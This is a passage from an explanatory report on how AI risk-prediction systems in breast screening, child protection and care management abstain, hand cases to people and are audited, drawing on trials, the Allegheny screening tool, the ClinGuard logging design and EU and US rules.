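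Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, the reading workload fell by 44%. This is the best evidence so far that a programme can use predicted risk to decide how much human attention each case gets without missing more disease.

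MASAI does not isolate the effect of the routing, because the software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, and the marks may account for the extra cancers found. To separate the two effects, a trial would need a group in which two radiologists read every scan with the marks. MASAI also provides little evidence about leaving scans unread, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan.

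The score is weakest on interval cancers, which matter most here. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some of these were probably invisible at the time, so a second reader would not have helped.

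The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports results from Danish radiologists' use of AI in routine screening. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading workload fell by a third. The women were not randomised, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

### Scans that nobody reads

A German study provides the best evidence on what would happen if AI cleared mammograms by itself. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. The software tagged 56.7% of scans as normal. It also had a safety net that alerted radiologists when they were about to clear a scan the software had rated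 highly suspicious.

With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. The safety net led to the detection of 204 of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists still read the scans tagged as normal and found 20 cancers among 154,891 of them, which the programme would have missed if nobody had read those scans.

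Eisemann and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the AI had cleared some scans without a radiologist reading them. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. When radiologists read every scan, detection was 17.6% higher. This comparison separates the effect of clearing scans from the effect of the AI's help with the rest better than MASAI does. Nearly all of the gain in detection comes from that help, and clearing scans reduces the gain slightly.

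The figure of 20 is probably too low. The AI also scored the control group's scans, but the radiologists there did not see its tags. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the AI classified as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, while radiologists who could see the tags found 1.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such cancers. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI for easier scans. But a "normal" tag could also make radiologists look less closely. Those using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans without a tag.

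Neither count includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The modelled scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they do now, although cancer would be more than twice as common in those scans.

A more cautious arrangement keeps one human reader for every scan and lets the AI replace the second only when it agrees with the first. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, simulated this for 10,889 women in Aberdeen whose scans were also all read by two people. When the AI could confirm both recalls and clearances, human readings would have fallen by 44%, and the programme would have missed one of the 106 cancers that routine screening found. When the AI could confirm only clearances, at a more sensitive setting, human readings would have fallen by 37% and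 the programme would have missed none of those cancers.

Even with no misses among 106 cancers, the true miss rate could be almost 3%. The interval cancers are not yet known, and the simulation could not capture how a reader behaves when working with only the AI.

In live use, the AI also gave staff extra work by flagging 1,345 scans that the human readers had cleared. After these scans were reviewed again, radiologists recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer.

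The savings apply only to scans that the AI can read. It rejected about 10% as outside its intended use, which reduces the 37% saving to about 33%. A software fault kept the images of another 4,992 women from reaching the AI. They were not harmed, because two radiologists were reading every scan anyway. In a programme that had already cut its staff to match the expected saving, all of those scans would have gone back to the remaining radiologists, and the saving over the whole period would have been about 23%.

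## Evidence from child welfare and social care

Hospitals can usually check an alarm or a scan against a later diagnosis, but child protection agencies rarely have an equivalent check. When an agency receives a report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, staff decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. If nobody visits, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger.

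### Why no default is neutral

An agency's decisions determine which outcomes enter its records. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a decision by the authorities, so it is an imperfect measure of abuse. A child who suffers at home counts as safe if no one makes another report. If staff investigate one group more readily, the records will probably show more removals in that group, and a model trained on them may rate the group as riskier than it is.

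A medical system that abstains can usually leave the patient with usual care, but in child protection, leaving a family alone can endanger the child. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together* that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, and about 37% of US children go through one before adulthood.

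If missing a child in danger is k times as bad as an unneeded investigation, investigating is better when the chance that the child is in danger is above 1/(k + 1), which is 10% when k = 9. An agency that never investigates when its system abstains is acting as if the chance were below that threshold for every child in those cases.

Investigating every case on which the system abstains also leaves fewer visits for other families, because agencies can't visit everyone. Suppose an agency can investigate 450 of 1,000 reports and its system abstains on 75. At the usual rate, about 34 of those 75 families would get a visit. If the agency visits all 75, it can visit about 41 fewer of the other families.

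### How scores reach call workers in Allegheny County

The tool uses county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier reports and contact with the courts and jail, to give each child a score from 1 to 20. The call worker sees only the highest score in the household. State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the statute defines it, so the score matters only for the remaining reports, which mostly concern neglect. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the current rules for those reports.

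| Highest score and children's ages | What the worker sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1–12, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| Any other combination | The number | None |

Supervisors can override both defaults, and the county says they regularly do. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) add in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk case without an investigation, but investigating a low-risk case doesn't require this approval. Investigators never see the score, so it can't directly influence their conclusions.

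Like CoDoC, the tool leaves cases with mid-range scores for people to decide. But a high-scoring prediction can still be uncertain. In a similar Colorado tool, the top score corresponds to a 48% chance of removal, which is so close to even that Chow's rule would call for abstaining. Investigating by default at that score makes sense only because missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unneeded visit.

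Families have no part in these overrides. An Associated Press investigation on the Pulitzer Center website reports that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. Allegheny County published a reply to the investigation in May 2022. Its website also lists a response from Carnegie Mellon researchers to what the county's Department of Human Services calls inaccuracies in the coverage of the researchers' work.

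Allegheny County still uses its screening tool. The county Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense, and a 2026 article by Rittenhouse and colleagues treats version 3 as the latest. By contrast, Oregon stopped using an algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about racial equity.

### When the tool showed wrong scores

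For part of its first 17 months, the tool received wrong data because a software fault made some database queries return zero when the true value was different. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others.

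Scores that were too high caused more trouble. At the time, a high enough removal score made an investigation "mandatory" unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers sent investigators in 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake, compared with about 45% of cases overall. Some wrongly labelled families would have been investigated anyway, since their correct scores were often only slightly lower, but others may have been investigated because of the label.

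De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against faulty scores. This was true of the fault they studied, but the conditions were favourable. The workers could still open the original records, which held the correct values, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If a model misjudges a complete and accurate record, workers have no more accurate record to consult. Newer staff may also have less practice reading the records. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the fault affected only a small share of reports and that most displayed scores were close to the correct scores, so the episode is a mild test of the human fallback.

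According to interviews cited in the county's review, some call workers felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of overriding it. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out how it worked.

### Workers, the tool and racial gaps

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the workers had reduced racial disparities. The county then told them that the data contained errors, including identification numbers that could cause one child to be counted several times. They repeated the analysis on corrected data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

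| Corrected data | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The corrected data still support the main result, but not the earlier comparison of accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%. The corrected figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy here also means agreement with later removals, which workers were not trying to predict.

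Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The size of the gap also depends on an assumed cut-off. The tool-only figures match the shares of children whom the tool rated as high risk. Investigating all of them would have meant investigating 58% of all children, more than workers did. If only the "mandatory" cases had led to investigations, the gap would have been 11.7 points, still wider than the workers' gap. But the workers' gap was almost the same before and after the tool arrived, so this study is better evidence against automating the decision than evidence that the tool made workers fairer.

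Rittenhouse and colleagues make the before-and-after comparison more carefully, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The researchers estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points overall and, among the reports with the highest scores, narrowed a 9.2-point gap by 6.0 points, or 65%. The county's 2024 review puts this last reduction at 83%, a figure from an earlier version of the study. The overall gap partly widened again in later years, but the improvement among the highest-scoring reports lasted.

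The study also counts reports that staff closed but that were followed by a child's removal within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children. This suggests that the default to investigate high-scoring cases caught some children whom staff would have missed. This measure misses children whose abuse never came to the agency's attention. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool, and a before-and-after study can't rule out other changes in the county as the cause.

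Usual care by call workers was a far from perfect fallback. According to the county, before the tool was introduced, call workers investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones, although "risk" means the tool's own estimate. They also had little chance to improve, because they almost never learned what happened to a family after their decision. A team that hands cases to people should tell those people how the cases turned out.

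### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the strongest test of such a tool, a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score came with no default, and the teams kept full discretion.

The trial avoids much of the problem of unseen outcomes by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, but the plausible range runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The number of investigations did not rise, so the improvement did not come from investigating more families. Hospital records don't capture the distress that an unnecessary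 investigation causes.

The chance of an investigation barely depended on the child's score, with or without the tool. But children whose cases the teams closed came to less harm when the score was available, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time for the new allegation.

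Almost all of the scores' benefit came from cases in which the team's notes expressed uncertainty, which made up about half of all cases. The teams' uncertainty is not the same as the model's, but the two may overlap. If they do, a layer that withholds scores when the model is uncertain would remove them where they help most.

For 11% of the children in the group with access, the team tried to look up a score but the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as the control group. They apparently missed the benefit of the score but were otherwise no worse off, as one would hope from a fallback to usual care. However, the comparison is small, and the failures were not randomly assigned.

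### Choosing between medical and social support

Care-management programmes must choose what kind of help to offer, as well as whether to visit. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned policy that chooses among nine actions for Waymark members in Virginia and Washington state. The actions include help with food, housing, transport, utilities and childcare, support for mental health, substance use or a chronic condition, and watchful waiting. The system blocks actions that clinicians consider unsuitable for the member, then picks one of the rest.

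The study used the records of 3,175 people and held back 318 of them for testing. A second model, also fitted to the records, simulated these people's outcomes. It predicted that 46% would have an emergency visit or hospital admission under the policy, compared with 58% under usual care, a difference of 12 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 21.8).

The policy recommended support for substance use in 26% of cases, while staff had chosen it in fewer than 0.1%. The records therefore contain almost no evidence about how well a quarter of the policy's recommendations work. Basu and colleagues used SARSA, a learning method that estimates the value of actions under the policy that produced the records. They chose it partly because they expected it to stay close to existing practice, but it did not do so for substance use support. A second calculation estimated a similar benefit, and they take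 this as a sign that hidden confounding is unlikely, but that method adjusts only for facts in the records.

Reviewers who read 200 cases credited the policy with recognising links such as the one between food insecurity and diabetes. But the policy recommended food assistance in 1% of cases, while staff did so in 9%, and housing assistance in 3%, while staff did so in 10%. If the policy is wrong, members could lose practical help that staff would have given them. Basu and colleagues, all Waymark employees, call for a randomised trial.

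### How often staff choose the wrong service

*Measuring and reducing intervention misalignment in next best action selection*, a 2026 preprint from the same company, tries to measure how often existing practice matches people to the wrong service. Its supplement, by Basu, Sheth and Patel, counts a mismatch when another service would lower the person's predicted risk of an acute event within 90 days by at least two percentage points. Among 6,995 people held back for testing, existing routing produced a mismatch for 27.0% and the preprint's policy, PEARL, for 2.0%.

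If the first figure is even roughly right, a safety layer that hands cases to staff relies on a fallback that often errs. The figure was far worse, at 90.9%, for 242 people with several serious illnesses and at least two previous hospital stays, whom a risk threshold would be most likely to refer to staff. But a fixed margin of two points is easier to exceed when risks are high. All the decisions were also judged against a model's predictions, and staff may have known something that was missing from the record.

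The comparison with PEARL depends on the margin. When Basu and colleagues cut it from two points to one, PEARL's mismatch rate rose to 81.3%, above that of existing routing. The rates at the two margins imply that PEARL rarely chose a service more than two points worse than the best available, but that for about 79% of people it chose one between one and two points worse.

The supplement's claim that such small differences are clinically negligible is doubtful. The estimated event rate under PEARL appears to be about 2.7%, so one percentage point is more than a third of the average risk. At the earlier exchange rate of 50 staff hours per admission, avoiding that extra risk would justify half an hour of staff time. A team should therefore compare both the average extra risk under each approach, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, and the share of people above a cut-off.

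The published figures also conflict. Raising the margin can only reduce mismatches, yet PEARL's rate is 2.0% at two points and 2.9% at five. The supplement also lists the one-point margin a second time, with the other settings unchanged, this time reporting that PEARL kept its lead. Until the authors explain these discrepancies, a team shouldn't rely on the 2.0% figure.

The study compares the same people before and after administrative events, such as enrolment in a programme, that switch care management on or off. This comparison can help show whether care management works, but it provides much weaker evidence about which service suits whom, because staff still chose the service. The authors plan a randomised trial that would introduce the policy in stages.

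### The nearest examples of abstention

None of these social services has a system that abstains when its prediction is too uncertain. The JMIR AI policy always chooses an action, and even watchful waiting is a recommendation to do nothing for now rather than an abstention. The study doesn't report how often its safety check blocked unsuitable actions or whether this prevented harm.

The closest example of an abstention rule comes from Allegheny County, where the tool showed a score only when it had enough information. In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, 92.5% of reports had a score, and workers decided the other 7.5% without one. The study left these unscored reports out, so it doesn't show whether the children in them fared better or worse than similar children with scores.

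An agency could measure the effect of withholding scores with the test suggested earlier for hospital alarms. It would take the reports whose scores a safety layer would withhold and show the score for a random half of them. It should then compare the two halves on hospital visits for all the children, as in Colorado, and on the number of investigations, since a layer could reduce injuries simply by causing more families to be investigated.

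## Auditing the safety layer

An audit of a safety layer depends on records that let an outsider reconstruct every decision, including those nobody questioned at the time. The HeartSteps records do not allow this.

### What to log for each case

The table gives a possible log entry for the member with diabetes.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time | Two emergency visits last month, three unanswered texts, hospital data from 6 a.m. |
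| Risk and uncertainty | Predicted risk 6%, plausible range 4% to 9% |
| Withheld recommendation | Text message, with probability 0.8 |
| Threshold version | Limit of 3.77%, version 4 |
| Reason for abstaining | Predicted risk above the limit |
| Fallback used | Care coordinator's call list |
| Human decision | Home visit that afternoon, because the member sounded confused on the phone |
| Outcome | No unplanned admission within 30 days, according to insurance claims |

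The layer should write the same entry for the cases it keeps. If the entry omits the withheld recommendation, nobody can tell whether the fallback's action differed from the learned policy's. The entry should also give the source of the outcome, because a blank could mean that the member stayed well or left the health plan.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show what an auditor can do with a complete log. Their program worked through 546 emergency cases from old records by choosing from lists of options, such as ordering a scan or naming a diagnosis. It logs each question, the patient information available then, the probability of every option and the rule that turned the probabilities into an action. A reviewer can therefore rerun any step, or remove a test result and see whether the decision changes. When the team removed two blood tests,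 accuracy on pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports made no difference. Nobody can rerun a care coordinator's decision in this way, so coordinators have to write down their reasons at the time.

### Reasons for abstaining

*A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) proposes five types of abstention for a system that helps doctors choose an antibiotic before laboratory results arrive. The table applies them to outreach.

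| Type | Outreach example | What a sudden increase may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The hospital data are blank | A broken data connection |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The member has a condition that the rules don't cover | New kinds of members |
| Conflicting signals | One rule calls for a home visit and another forbids visits to that address | Rules that clash, or errors in the records |
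| Explicit exclusions | The member is a child, and the programme serves adults | A change in enrolment |
| Conservative ambiguity | Every check passes, but doubt remains about the right action | Rules that are too vague |

The antibiotic system follows fixed rules, so a layer around a learned policy needs at least two more types of reason. One is a predicted risk above the limit, which differs from an unknown risk and is HACO's only reason for blocking a case. The other is a technical failure.

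Gárate and colleagues define the types as non-overlapping, but one case can have both missing data and conflicting signals. If the software stops at the first failed check, the log will overstate whichever problem the software checks for first. A team that repairs its hospital data may find that many of the same cases still fail for another reason. Running all the checks and logging every failure avoids this.

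The framework has not been tested on patients. Its developers propose testing it on made-up cases, each with a correct answer fixed in advance, and they count an abstention as correct if the rules call for one. Passing such a test would show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are good for patients.

### Thresholds with a history

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that checks each action a language-model assistant proposes, such as sending a nursing home the paperwork for a patient leaving hospital. It uses fixed rules to approve the action, return it for revision, block it or send it to a person.

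Every threshold in ClinGuard has a version number, a permitted range, a named approver, a written reason and the date of its last recalibration. A new threshold starts in a silent run. After a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample that includes extra cases near the threshold. The person responsible for the threshold then chooses a value. Before changing any rule, the team reruns stored cases to see which ones the new rule would treat differently. Newly blocked cases need a review, and newly allowed ones need approval from a named person. A care team could copy this procedure with little more than a spreadsheet.

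ClinGuard also makes later edits to the log detectable. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and stores it in the next one. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An insider could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole log, so ClinGuard's design calls for regularly publishing the newest hash to an outside witness. Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took only 0.66 seconds.

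ClinGuard has not been tested on patients. Its developers planted faults in proposals, and the layer caught 91% of them in proposals based on simulated patients and 87% in those based on old hospital records. This was an easy test because the faults came from the same rules that the layer checks. In a separate test of its speed, the layer approved none of the 674 proposals, partly because the records lacked required forms. There is therefore no evidence yet that it can approve good proposals. Wu and colleagues plan a randomised trial at Duke University's hospitals.

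### What the routine checks reveal

A rising abstention rate is often the earliest sign of distribution shift, but the rise has to be larger than ordinary variation. The programme with 2,000 decisions a day expects 242 handovers. If decisions were independent, the daily count would fall between about 213 and 271 on 19 days out of 20, so a lasting rise to 255 would look normal on any single day.

ClinGuard uses a cumulative sum to catch small, persistent changes. Each day, the software subtracts 242 and a small allowance from the number of handovers, then adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 5, a rise to 255 handovers a day adds about 8 to the total each day, so an alarm set at 80 would sound after about ten days. The team should keep a separate total for each reason for abstention, because a fall in one kind can hide a rise in another.

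Harm among cases where the system did not abstain shows whether the layer still lets through only low-risk decisions. If this harm rises while the abstention rate stays the same, the risk model has probably become worse at ranking cases.

Harm among handed-over cases is harder to interpret. If it falls from 6.7% to 3%, the fallback may be preventing more harm, or the layer may be handing over healthier people. Comparing predicted risks before and after the fall helps only if the predictions are still accurate. A more reliable check is to randomly assign some borderline cases, where either route would be acceptable, to the fallback or the learned system.

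Both frequent and rare overrides can signal a problem. If staff reject a third of the recommendations for one group, the policy may not account for something about that group. Staff who reject none may have stopped reading them. ClinGuard's monitor raises an alarm when approvals reach 100% and nobody has recently changed the rules.

The team needs all these figures for each group, including the share of decisions blocked, which HACO's subgroup tables leave out. The choice of groups also matters, because a check by gender alone can miss differences by age. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested abstention in software that predicts pupils' answers to questions. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender, but it rose from 15–18% among younger pupils to 22–29% among older ones.

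### How abstention can widen gaps

Abstaining on uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy, but it can leave one group worse off. Suppose a model judges whether people need a specialist, and the safety layer abstains on 200 of 1,000 cases.

| | Cases | Right before abstention | Kept | Right among kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 810 (90%) | 740 | 720 (97%) |
| Group B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 60 | 40 (67%) |
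| Everyone | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 800 | 760 (95%) |

Average accuracy rises by seven percentage points, but the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 20 points to about 31. In group A, the layer removes 70 of the 90 mistakes. In group B, the model is often confident when it is wrong, so the layer removes only 10 of the 30 mistakes, along with 30 correct answers.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. One model looked for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then clear patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. Abstention doesn't help them, because the model's confidence in the wrong answer is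 high.

In a language task, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task using photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained the model for similar accuracy in every group before adding abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in all the groups. Training this way requires data on each person's group, which some programmes don't record.

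Later studies changed the abstention rule instead. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertainty alone made predictions of income and reoffending more accurate but less fair. Also rejecting predictions likely to be unfair brought the groups' error rates closer together but slightly reduced the accuracy gain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that confidence-based rules affect small subgroups unevenly, and that checks on broad groups can miss this. For example, a programme might have similar abstention rates for women and men, and across languages, but a much higher rate for older women who speak little English.

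Unequal abstention can also be a legal problem. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analysed credit and reoffending decisions under UK law. They argue that abstention creates two tracks, with some people getting a decision supported by software and others waiting for an unaided one. If those who wait are mainly from a protected group, a limit that looks neutral may be unlawful discrimination. They prefer to show staff every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but acknowledge that this could make decisions better or worse. Seeing the software's output made people less accurate in the wildlife study but helped the Colorado social workers with uncertain cases, so a care team should test both designs on its own staff.

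### Why kept cases need random review

Staff review every case the safety layer refers to them, but perhaps none of the cases it leaves to the model. Serious errors in those cases can then go unnoticed for years. For example, the German breast scans tagged as normal included 20 cancers, which might have gone unnoticed for that long if nobody had read the scans.

Outcome data fill part of the gap, since an admission appears in the insurance claims whether or not anyone reviewed the decision. They don't show whether a member needed help with food and got a routine text instead. The team should pick kept cases at random rather than rely on complaints, because the people who complain are unlikely to be typical. Reviewers should judge each decision on the frozen inputs before they learn the outcome.

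*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) examines the same problem in payment fraud, where reviews use up the staff time that automation is supposed to save. In one dataset with a three-day delay in results, staff had to review 27% of all payments when the system audited 5% at random. At an audit rate of 10%, the total fell to 23%, because the better evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, it rose to 38%. The best rate for a care programme will differ and has to be calculated from local costs.

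Deng also proves that old audits alone can't bound today's error rate, because the rate could have changed by any amount since. A team has to assume a maximum rate of change and allow for it. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 0.5%, and the team assumes the rate has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points since the audit. The audit then has to show a rate below 0.4%, which takes about 750 error-free cases instead of 600.

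### The price of an audit

The figure of 600 comes from the formula that Li and Yu used for tests without errors. If n random cases contain no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, reviewers therefore need about 3/0.005, or 600, cases with no serious errors, though the exact number is 598.

Separate assurances for ten groups require reviewing 6,000 cases in total. At 12 minutes each, that is 1,200 staff hours, or 200 days of work for a reviewer with six productive hours a day. The nine reviewers in the staffing example have less than six spare hours a day between them and need those to keep the queue short, so the audit needs its own budget.

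Even 1,200 hours may be too few, for two reasons:

- A good system can easily fail. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, a group has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 cases without an error. The chance that all ten groups do so is about 1 in 400. A plan that allows one error per group needs about 950 cases in each, and raises a group's chance of passing to 76%.
- Ten tests give ten chances of a false assurance. Keeping the overall chance at 5% takes about 1,060 error-free cases per group, or roughly 2,100 hours in total.

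The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error and that the cases are independent. If reviewers notice only four in five serious errors, the required sample rises from 600 cases to 750. Sampling one decision per member avoids counting the same person's circumstances several times.

A programme that can't review 600 cases in every group can accept a looser limit, since showing a rate below 1% takes half as many cases. It can also start with the groups that have the highest abstention rates or the least data. It shouldn't review 600 cases in total and claim a rate below 0.5% for every group, because with ten groups of 60 cases, the upper limit for each is about 5%.

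### Abstention as a hidden refusal

An institution could use abstention to keep a group away from a service. It would label their cases uncertain and send them to a slow review with extra paperwork, instead of refusing them openly. Many would give up, and the records would show few refusals and make the institution look cautious.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a dishonest owner can make a model underconfident about a chosen group while its predictions stay accurate. Checking accuracy alone would not reveal this, but an auditor can compare confidence with accuracy. If a model gives its answers for one group a 60% chance of being right, and 95% of them are right, its uncertainty about that group is not genuine.

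The auditor has to compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence, because an average can hide the manipulation. In a test on loan data where the manipulation affected about 2% of applicants, the average gap rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap at the affected level of confidence was about 11 points. The auditor's reference cases must also include enough people from the affected group, and an institution that chooses the cases itself could leave them out. A large gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated without any manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues add a cryptographic proof that the confidence figures come from the model in question, so a company can keep the model secret. The proof took under a second per case for simple models but over five minutes for a large image model.

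In outreach, an institution could do the same by inflating a group's predicted risk. An auditor could check for this by comparing predicted and actual harm in records from before the launch, when the layer could not yet have affected anyone's care.

These checks won't catch an institution that hasn't tampered with its model but sets a stricter limit for one group or understaffs the fallback that serves it. Because methods such as FG-FARL set a separate limit for each group, the institution must log which limit applied to each person and why. The auditor should also follow people after the handover and compare how long each group waits and how many people eventually get the service. If two groups both have an abstention rate of 12%, but one waits two days and the other six weeks, the abstention rates won't show that the second group is in effect being refused the service.

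### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, sets duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential services, including health care, and those that triage emergency patients. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the systems work and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many audits. For example, auditing a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years requires logs kept for more than two years.

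Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. High-risk AI built into regulated products, which included many medical devices in the 2024 text, has until August 2028. The duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight did not change, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have only gained Brussels time.

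A care team that adapts someone else's product should take legal advice early. According to Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), an organisation takes on the maker's duties if it substantially modifies a system or puts it to a high-risk use. Adding a safety layer or changing its thresholds might count as a substantial modification.

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. The main documents on clinical AI that Wu and colleagues list are guidance or voluntary standards. In draft guidance from 2025, the FDA asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices to monitor performance, manage changes and check for bias across subgroups. Separate FDA guidance covers plans in which a maker declares changes to a model in advance. Both, like the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices, concern medical devices, so they may not cover software that only decides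 whom to phone.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued guidance for them in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI. The guidance has seven elements, including continuing quality monitoring, checks for bias, staff training and voluntary reporting of safety events. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, offers a general framework for managing AI risks. Neither document sets a number of cases to review or a maximum abstention rate for any group, so each programme has to choose its own figures and be ready to defend them.
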